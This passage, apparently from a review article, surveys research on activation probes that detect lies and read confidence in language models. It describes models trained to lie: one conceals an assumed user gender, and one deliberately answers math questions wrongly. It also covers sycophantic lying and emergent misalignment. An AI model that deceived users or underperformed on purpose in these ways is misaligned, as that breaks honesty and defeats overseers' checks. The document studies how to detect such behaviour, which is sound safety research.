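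Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary replies, instead of from each reply's average score. Pooling gives long replies more weight than short ones. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 percent of the deceptive role-play replies instead of 96 percent. The mistake doesn't affect AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

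Cooney and colleagues then trained probes of this kind on 31 newer open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and added one of 64 prompts that encourage lying or one of 64 that encourage honesty. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies classified as honest. The median was 0.84, ranging from 0.64 for the small Qwen3-4B to 0.95 for several larger models. The probes tended to score higher on more capable models.

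The probes did much worse on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie. One model assumed every user was a woman. It chose feminine word forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Another deliberately made mistakes on mathematics questions in English. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning for signs of the hidden belief, because a model that has only learned to produce a denial may not be lying.

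Across the 13 models trained this way, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.85 for prompted lies on the models they were built from. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probes could still partly rank lies above honest replies, but the threshold set on ordinary replies barely separated the two. For example, if every lie scores 0.4, every honest reply scores 0.2 and the threshold is 0.9, the AUROC is 1, but the probe detects none of the lies and its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

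The probe's balanced accuracy was also 0.5 when a prompt told an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret, so the training was not the main reason for this failure. Another type of probe reads the activation at the model's answer to a follow-up question, "did you lie?" It scored 0.85 on the prompted secret, but its median score on the trained models was only 0.65.

### Obedience, wording and other substitutes for lying

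A probe may detect something that merely accompanied dishonesty in its training data, such as a model saying it doesn't know the answer, which is a lie only if the model does know. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they had answered correctly elsewhere. Of the 139 lies from Llama-3.3-70B, 125 were denials of knowledge. A rule that flags every such denial as a lie, without reading any activations, has an AUROC of 0.916.

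They therefore compared only the 78 lies and 112 honest denials that used exactly the same sentence. They tested directions based on the difference between a model's average activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. In Llama and Qwen, their main directions of this kind did no better than random ones on these replies.

A direction for knowledge worked somewhat better. To build it, Al Zami and colleagues had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the tested model can answer and 60 that nobody can. They followed each question with the same scripted denial and took the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth. On the benchmark as a whole, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies when the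 threshold was set to flag 1 percent of honest answers.

Probes can also fail by detecting obedience instead of honesty. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the default assistant and half from characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In a second version, the researchers placed both the true and the false answers after the character prompt.

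They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule. The prompt is to calculate 7 + 6 and give the number in square brackets. The two candidate answers are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is incorrect but follows the format. The table shows how well probes ranked correct answers above incorrect ones in Llama-3.3-70B, measured by AUROC.

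| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements by the assistant | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

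The first two rows are the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In the last column, all the earlier probes in the table tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. This makes sense because developers train chat models to be honest, so dishonesty and disobedience usually occur together.

The last row shows results for von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data included yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so the probe could not treat obedience as truth. Its perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove this problem. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more informative, because the training data contained no characters.

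Removing the known substitutes doesn't guarantee that a probe will work, though. In Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the bracket test and two similar ones. But when both answers followed the character prompt, its AUROC was only 0.171, so something else must have affected its scores.

Another approach is to train a separate probe for each type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B with 16 types. The probe trained for a type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of the 16 cases, and many probes detected hoaxes and forgeries well. Different kinds of deception therefore seem to share part of their signal.

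### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues measured how much different kinds of truth and lying have in common. They began with five kinds of truth:

- definitional: a triangle has three sides
- empirical: Paris is the capital of France
- logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C
- fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor
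- ethical: whether an action, such as telling a jury the truth, is wrong

A separate probe was trained for each of the five kinds of statement, using layer 33 activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct averaged over the words of the statement. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of its own kind and also worked well on the other four. Statements about Middle-earth and about geometry have little in common apart from being true or false, so this transfer is good evidence for a shared direction.

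The same probes did little better than chance, at about 0.55, on two kinds of lie. The first was sycophantic lying, or giving up a believed answer to please the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions to find out which answers it preferred, then asked again as a user who claimed a relevant doctorate and proposed an answer. The model switched to the user's answer in 8.5 percent of cases. The researchers paired each switch with a case in which the same user proposed the answer the model already preferred. Because the model agreed with the user both times, a probe could not succeed by detecting agreement.

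The model deferred to an expert less often when it was more confident, so it may have changed its belief when it did defer. But a probe trained on these examples distinguished switches from honest agreement almost perfectly. The activations therefore still contained information about the conflict with the model's original answer, but the other truth probes didn't detect it.

In expectation-inverted lying, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie in this setting because it violates the user's expectations. It isn't a lie under the definition that Cooney and colleagues use, since the model would be saying something it believes. With Ying and colleagues' labels, a probe that detected literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and a probe that detected whether a statement meets expectations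 would have an AUROC near 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that neither truth nor expectation fully determines the probe's output.

A single probe trained on all the domains worked well on each of them, including both kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist even when a probe trained on one domain fails to find them. But the success of a joint probe doesn't show that the model has a general representation of truth. Suppose true and false facts have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while honest and flattering answers have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies all four correctly, although the two domains use perpendicular directions. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is stronger evidence, because those probes succeeded on domains they weren't trained on.

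### Comparing probes by their readings

The cosine similarity between two probes was a poor guide to whether one would work on the other's domain. For most pairs of domains it was close to zero, even for definitional and empirical truth, where transfer was nearly perfect. Ying and colleagues replaced it with a version weighted by covariance:

sim(u, v) = (u · Σv) / √[(u · Σu)(v · Σv)].

Here u and v are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain. The formula gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more.

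For example, let u be (1, 3) and v be (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to be nearly opposite. Now suppose the first number in the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. The weighted similarity is

(100 − 9) / (100 + 9) ≈ 0.83.

The probes differ only in how they treat the second number, which hardly varies, so their outputs are usually similar. Across all pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary similarity explained 56 percent.

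The weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data, so stretching the activation space and adjusting the probes to match doesn't change it. This avoids the problem that Yao and colleagues raised about angles between probes. The close fit is also less surprising, because if a probe trained on flattery is nearly always right about flattery, another probe whose readings correlate strongly with its readings must do well too.

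This is another reason not to infer separate representations from the nearly perpendicular directions that Armstrong and colleagues found for different kinds of questions. The weighted similarity is less useful for predicting whether a probe will catch a new kind of lie, because calculating it requires labelled examples of that kind of lie to train a second probe.

### Erasing truth one direction at a time

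Ying and colleagues used two erasure methods to find out how widely truth directions are shared. They first trained a probe on all domains, erased its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each worked across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 percent on logical statements to 100 percent on insider trading.

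After also erasing directions shared by smaller groups of domains, the researchers trained new probes on one domain at a time. These probes generally still worked in their own domain but were close to chance in the others. Llama therefore has some information about truth that is specific to individual domains, even though probes trained without erasure transfer well across domains.

The other method, LEACE, removes everything that a linear probe could use to predict one kind of truth. New probes for the remaining kinds still worked perfectly in their own domains, but each now transferred to only some of the others, and the failures depended on which kind of truth the researchers had erased. From all these results, Ying and colleagues estimated that most of the shared structure belongs to groups of three to six domains. The "spectrum" in the title runs from directions for a single domain to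 directions for all of them.

Sycophantic lying seems to be further from the other kinds of truth in chat models than in base models, which have only been through pretraining. Probes trained on all the other kinds except ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, it fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily.

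Ying and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chat models flatter more. The comparison doesn't show whether the new geometry causes the flattery or the other way round, and training that rewards agreement could produce both.

Steering ranked the directions differently from probing. Ying and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter chat model on factual questions, pairing each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Adding a domain-specific direction at layer 15 raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5 percent on average, mostly by making the wrong one less likely. Adding the general direction lowered the odds by about 7 percent.

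Their explanation is that the general direction may be a sum of domain-specific ones, like (1, 1) in the toy example, and the model may use only the domain-specific ones. The choice of test also favored the domain-specific directions, because many of them came from factual statements, while the general direction also reflected flattery. The direction for flattery alone did even more harm than the general one. All of these effects were small and rarely changed an answer.

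### Facts that change sides during a conversation

Most truth probes rely on a direction having the same meaning throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then used logistic regression on basic science questions to find a direction for factuality.

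Their main measure is a margin, the probe's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over all questions. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question contributes 5. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the signs swap and the question contributes −3.

#### Opposite day

A very short conversation caused such a swap. The user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples followed, one claiming that the Earth is larger than the sun. On new science questions, the false answers then lay further towards the factual side than the true ones. A direction for ethical behavior reversed in the same way, and both effects also appeared in Qwen3 14B.

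The probe may have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples, labelled by what is actually true. Its direction had to separate true from false answers whether or not the model was playing the game. They used this probe for the main experiments.

#### Consciousness and chakras

They then inserted two long conversations into the model's context as if it had taken part in them. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. General science answers mostly stayed where they were, but answers about the topic of the conversation swapped sides. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

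| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, consciousness conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| General facts, chakras conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The right answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) are open to dispute, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

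Other models or earlier researchers had written the replies in these conversations. When the researchers had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, matching the original user's messages as closely as they could, the answers swapped sides again. In a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the direction switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was.

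Stories had much less effect than the conversations. The margin hardly moved after the model had apparently written a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model.

At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message asking the model to review its replies, followed by a self-critical answer. The margin for the chakras questions then moved back towards the correct side but did not fully recover. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts also shrank.

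The swaps were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Contrast-consistent search was even less stable than the labelled probe. Its directions often did worse than chance after a conversation, even on general facts.

#### Steering that reverses

In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues took activations from just before the model answers and found a direction that predicts "Yes". Adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" both with no earlier conversation and after the consciousness conversation. After the chakras conversation, it made the model more likely to answer "No".

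So a steering vector tested on short prompts, and even in one long conversation, may have the opposite effect in another. This reversal doesn't show that the model uses the factuality direction to choose its answers, because the steering used a different direction at an earlier position. Lampinen and colleagues also tested only a few conversations, since each topic needed its own set of questions.

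### A role, an expected answer or a belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the factuality direction depends on the role the model is playing. The scripted argument fits this well, because the direction changed with the speaker even though the earlier text was still in context. Their hypothesis would also explain why stories have little effect, since the model can tell a story without speaking as one of its characters.

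If this is right, a probe can't distinguish a sincere assistant from a character who sincerely holds false beliefs. Someone checking a suspicious reply would have to copy the claim into a fresh conversation and compare the probe's readings in the two conversations.

However, other studies found that role-play alone has little effect on truth probes' readings. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama-3.3-70B play historical people such as Darwin. They compared a probe's readings on false claims the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, with its readings on false claims the person would have rejected. They scaled the readings so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also challenged the model after it asserted the claims, to see whether it would defend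 them.

| Training | Change in the probe's reading | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% |
| Longer character training | +0.12 | 62% |
| Training that caused broad misbehavior | +0.28 | 56% |

The last row is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave much more generally. The examples here were bad medical advice. The row's probe figure comes from false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, and its other figure covers a wider set of claims.

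A prompt alone made the model identify as the historical person every time, but the person's false beliefs still scored close to other falsehoods. Claims the person would have believed shifted slightly more towards "true" than claims the person would have rejected, but the role-play didn't switch the answers between "true" and "false".

von Klinski and colleagues provide similar evidence. Their best probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.9 in all three models they tested, one of which was the same Gemma 3 27B that Lampinen and colleagues used. In another of their tests, the prompt says that a character named Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with this. Several older probes still ranked 42 above 13 perfectly or almost perfectly.

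The studies differ in ways that might explain the conflict. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, although they report similar results when the statements came from the model. Sturgeon's and von Klinski's teams both set up the character in a prompt, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used conversations in which the model's earlier replies seemed to commit it to the claims. Repeated commitment may matter more than an assigned character. Running the von Klinski team's probe on the chakras conversation would test this.

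The direction may instead track which answer the model predicts people would judge correct. This would explain why the first probe reversed on opposite day and why so many probes preferred "[11]" to "(13)". It also fits Poulis and colleagues' finding that asking a model to judge correctness can change the direction.

Lampinen and colleagues' second probe is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because its training included opposite day and the answers about chakras still swapped sides. But that training only made the probe robust to one explicit instruction. After a long conversation in praise of chakras, the model may predict that the user will accept a different answer, even though nobody has asked for falsehoods.

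A probe that tracks the expected answer instead of the truth would be the worst case for anyone checking honesty. A flattering model gives the answer it predicts the user will approve of, so the probe would classify the flattery as true. It could also classify an honest answer as false when that answer contradicts the user. Training on examples where the truth and the expected answer differ, as von Klinski and colleagues did, helps with the cases researchers think to include.

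It is also possible that the direction tracks what the model represents as true, and that the conversation changes this representation. The stability of general facts is consistent with this, as are the implanted falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues' probes classified as true. A probe would then check honesty, but it would miss falsehoods that the conversation had led the model to represent as true.

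This reading is hard to accept for the conversations because the changes happened so quickly. In the scripted argument, the model would have to change its mind about its own consciousness with every turn, and a single self-critical reply partly restored the original answers about chakras. The reading is more plausible for the models in Sturgeon and colleagues' study that had deeper training, because they often defended the false claims when challenged and used them in later reasoning.

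The three explanations make different predictions about a character who lies. After the chakras conversation, a user could ask the model to stay in character but deny to a skeptical visitor that chakras have any power. The probe should label this denial false if the direction tracks the character's beliefs, and true if it tracks the expected answer. If the conversation has really changed the model's own belief and the direction tracks that belief, the probe should label the denial false both in character and after the model drops the character.

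## Confidence: whether a model's certainty is a direction, and what it tracks

A lie detector looks for a conflict between what a model writes and what it represents. A model can also be uncertain without any such conflict, and its users need to know when it is. Researchers have searched activations for this uncertainty too, but their papers use "confidence" to mean several things, which may not agree. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and a model wrongly answers "Sydney".

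| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Truth of a statement the model reads ("Canberra is the capital of Australia") | True |
| Correctness of the model's own answer | Incorrect |
| Probability the model gives its answer | 60% |
| Verbal confidence, which the model states when asked | "90 percent" |

Most truth probes are meant to read the first quantity. The last two are part of the model's output, so measuring them doesn't require a probe, though activations may show where the verbal confidence comes from. Users care most about correctness, which the output doesn't reveal directly.

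Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence, so halving all of a well-calibrated model's confidence scores would make it badly calibrated but leave its AUROC unchanged.

### Predicting mistakes from the question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied self-evaluation without looking for directions. They showed a model several of its own answers to a question and asked for the probability that a particular one was true. Accuracy was higher when they kept only the questions on which the model gave a sampled answer a probability above 0.5. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question at all, and the predictions changed when the prompt included source material or hints.

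Later researchers asked whether a linear probe could make such predictions from an unmodified model. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations after the model had read a question but before it wrote anything. Their probes, trained on trivia, predicted which questions the model would get right, including on other knowledge datasets. In three model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes were more accurate than the model's verbal predictions. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of a programming task predicted whether the model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

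A probe that predicts correctness before the model answers can't be checking the answer, so it may only be detecting hard questions. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of geography questions and 30 percent of sports questions right, and a test contains equally many of each. A probe that detects only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.81, although it couldn't predict which sports questions the model will get wrong.

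*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) controls for this with baselines that use features of the prompt, including the category of the question. A probe on the activations predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline across all questions, and 2.5 points less accurately on questions about obscure subjects. Both differences were within the noise. The paper argues that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its activations must encode the refusal somewhere, whereas correctness depends on the world and the model need not represent it.

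Question difficulty can't fully explain why probes predict correctness, though. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. The probe also had some ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant. But across questions, a reader of the visible text could predict correctness about as well as the probe, so the probe may not have detected anything missing from the text.

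### What activations add to the output

If a probe detects errors only because it picks up the probability of the answer, one could read that probability from the output instead. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3 percent of the probes' signal on average across 14 models. The amount left depended on a model's architecture and training.

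In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to a baseline built from the output always helped, but not by much. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model, while on a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, it rose by 0.004 or less. That task left little room for improvement, since knowing which identifier the question was about already gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen.

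A large gain can also reflect a weak baseline. Armstrong and colleagues calculated difference-in-means directions for correctness from only 50 questions each. For each new question, they picked the option with the largest projection. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was correct for 80.4 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a dataset designed to elicit misconceptions. Picking the option to whose text the model assigned the highest probability was correct for only 28.7 percent.

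The gain for this model was smaller on science questions, at 13.4 percentage points. But the baseline may be unfavorable to the model, because the probability of a text also depends on its wording, and the model never sees the options side by side. Labeling the options with letters and reading the model's choice from its output would be a stronger comparison.

Armstrong and colleagues used a direction made from science questions to choose among five free-form answers that a model had written to each trivia question. The chosen answers were correct 35.3 percent of the time, slightly below the 36.0 percent for the model's default answers. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was available would have given 46.7 percent.

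#### Shortcuts in the answer

Bhandari and colleagues suspected that correctness probes often fail on new datasets because they learn shortcuts, such as that short answers tend to be right. To avoid this, they trained probes to judge whether an added "True" or "False" fits the answer. In the training data, half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones ended in "True", and the rest ended in "False", so the length of an answer alone could not predict whether the added word fit.

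The table compares these probes with ones trained directly on whether an answer was correct. Both kinds were small non-linear networks trained on trivia questions, and the scores are their AUROCs on two other datasets.

| Model | Dataset | Trained on correctness | Trained on the added word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2b | PopQA | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.69 | 0.71 |
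| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.59 | 0.57 |

On new trivia questions, by contrast, the ordinary probes did better in Gemma and Llama. We would expect this if they relied on shortcuts specific to that dataset. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which may account for part of the difference.

The added word doesn't prevent every shortcut. If short answers tend to be right, a non-linear probe can still learn to match "True" with short answers and "False" with long ones. The better transfer suggests that the probes relied less on such patterns.

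The same labels also put linear probes at a disadvantage. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and let t be 1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The label is then c × t, which no linear probe can calculate from c and t. The colors of Othello discs pose the same problem. Bhandari and colleagues found that non-linear probes did better than linear ones on trivia, and they take this as evidence that a single direction misses part of the correctness signal. It could equally mean that the model had not finished comparing its answer with the added word.

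Some errors may be undetectable by any such probe. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. When a model recalls something associated with the subject but answers incorrectly, its activations largely overlap with those for correct answers. False answers without such an association are easier to detect.

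### Confidence the model computes before anyone asks

A model that is asked for its confidence could calculate it then, or could have already calculated it while answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a colon, after which the model gave its rating. A token can't receive information from later tokens, so the model's processing at the line break couldn't use the request for a rating.

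The researchers first steered with the difference between average activations for high and low confidence. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect, even though a linear probe could read confidence there.

Next they replaced the answer tokens with an average, to remove the information about what the model had answered, and its confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring only the original activation at the line break brought back part of the confidence. They also copied the line-break activation from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying between two high-confidence questions had no such effect, which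 makes it unlikely that the activation merely represented the content of the answer.

To trace the information's path, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens. Preventing the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than a control did. Preventing the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21 percent with a short prompt but had no effect with a longer one, perhaps because the information could travel through the tokens in between.

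These experiments are strong evidence that the model stores something about its confidence right after answering, but weaker evidence about what it stores. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10 percent of the variation in verbal confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38 percent. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But verbal confidence was worse at separating right from wrong answers than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

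### Answering or abstaining

A model with a measure of its own confidence could use it to decide when not to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models difficult factual questions with four options each. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

They measured confidence by the probability of the chosen option in the first round, after temperature scaling, which divides all of the model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. For GPT-4o, the best constant was 4.1. If one of two options leads by 8.2 points, its raw probability is 99.97 percent. Dividing by 4.1 reduces the lead to 2 points and the probability to 88 percent. The corrected confidence predicted GPT-4o's later abstentions much better than the question's difficulty did. At a confidence of about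 77 percent, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

For the steering experiment, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B and ranked questions by a margin:

m = (probability of the best answer) − (probability of abstaining).

They took 25 questions with a large margin and 25 with a small one, all of which the model had answered correctly, and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations. They added or subtracted this vector at the last token of the prompt, scaled to at most 6 percent of the activation's usual length. On 500 new questions, the model abstained 66.5 percent of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0 percent with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only slightly, from 59.2 percent in the first case to 53.7 percent in the second, even though it answered far more of them.

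This is a large effect for a small edit, but the vector may not represent confidence. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, which averaged 27 percent in the low group and 12 percent in the high group. Subtracting one group from the other therefore also captures a tendency to abstain.

The researchers used a statistical analysis to try to separate confidence from the decision to abstain. They attributed 67.1 percent of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2 percent to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. But because the model chooses the option with the highest probability, a shift in probability away from abstaining is almost the same as a decision not to abstain. The analysis therefore can't show that confidence came first. Vectors made when the model has no option to abstain would give a better test.

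### Correct answers and answers the model stands by

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Across eight models, verbal confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average gap in AUROC of 0.16. For the temperature-scaled probability of the answer, the average gap was close to zero.

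The gap alone doesn't show that verbal confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model rates four answers at 90, 70, 60 and 20 percent, and shows only those above 65. If the answers rated 90 and 60 are right, confidence predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, but it predicts which answers the model shows with an AUROC of 1, because the model chose them by their confidence.

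Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that the answer's probability could predict. If verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict almost nothing. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, it still predicted the decision (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The test assumes that the answer's probability captures most of the model's information about correctness. This is reasonable for these four models but more doubtful for the four reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long text.

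The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed a similar pattern. Right after the answer, before the model was asked whether to show or withhold it, a linear probe predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, the scores were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of this information appeared with the answer. The 0.53 is surprisingly low given how well Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted correctness from questions alone, but they used different models and questions.

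#### Splitting two confidence vectors

To find out whether verbal confidence affects the decision separately from the answer's probability, Kumaran made two vectors from activations recorded right after the answer. One was the average for high verbal confidence minus the average for low verbal confidence. The other did the same for the answer's probability. Call them v and p. The part of v that lies along p, and what is left of v without it, are

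shared part = [(v · p) / |p|²] p, separate part = v − shared part.

For example, let v be (3, 4) and p be (5, 0). Then v · p is 15 and |p|² is 25, so the part of v shared with p is (15/25) × (5, 0) = (3, 0), and the separate part is (0, 4). Splitting p against v in the same way leaves a separate part of (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to v.

The cosine similarity of v and p is 0.6 in this example. In the relevant layers of Gemma 4, it was between 0.35 and 0.48, so about 90 percent of each vector's length remains after the split. In Gemma 3, it reached about 0.80, and Kumaran didn't try to steer with the small remainders.

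In Gemma 4, subtracting the separate part of the verbal-confidence vector made the model abstain more often. Adding it had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. The separate part of the probability vector also changed how often the model abstained.

The experiment shows that the effect of v isn't limited to what it shares with p. It doesn't show that two independent signals influence the decision, because one could be enough. Suppose later layers read only the direction (1, 1). Adding (0, 4) changes their reading by 4, and adding (3.2, −2.4) changes it by 3.2 − 2.4 = 0.8, so both separate parts affect the decision through the same direction.

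### Perpendicular probes for accuracy and confidence

In Gemma 4, the probes for correctness and for the later decision had a cosine similarity of −0.01. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, also found that probes for correctness and verbal confidence were nearly orthogonal. They had each model answer the same questions 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with that share at 0.80. A second probe predicted verbal confidence, and its cosine similarity with the first was below 0.04 at every layer.

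Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about when it is likely to be wrong but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. The angle between their two probes is weak evidence for this, since probes with nearly perpendicular weights can still give similar readings, as probes for different kinds of truth did. When they compared differences in means instead, the similarity rose to 0.26 on prompts that asked only for a confidence rating. It fell to −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one response.

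Miao and Ungar call this change "reasoning contamination". A negative value would make sense if the model were more confident on the problems it gets wrong. It could also come from some other difference between the problems, because the researchers sorted the same questions once by accuracy and once by confidence.

For steering, they avoided such differences by comparing responses to the same question. They asked each question with 11 prompts that called for different levels of confidence, then averaged the difference in activations between confident and unconfident responses. The resulting vector can't reflect how hard a question is, though it might reflect what the prompt told the model to say. The table gives the average confidence the models stated on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when the researchers subtracted or added the vector.

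| Model | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.8% | 60.0% | 97.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 48.5% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.2% | 66.6% | 77.0% |

The vector used in these edits was 75 percent as long as a typical activation, compared with at most 6 percent in the abstention study. An edit this large can force an output without revealing much about how the model normally produces it.

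Miao and Ungar used the first probe to estimate how likely the model was to be right, then steered its stated confidence towards that estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. They steered it in a separate run from the one that produced the answer, because steering while the model solved the problem made it less accurate.

### When a reasoning model changes its mind

Reasoning models write out long solutions and often reconsider an answer after reaching it. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three 32-billion-parameter models. In about 87 percent of solutions, the model proposed only one distinct answer, yet on average it proposed an answer about eight times before it stopped.

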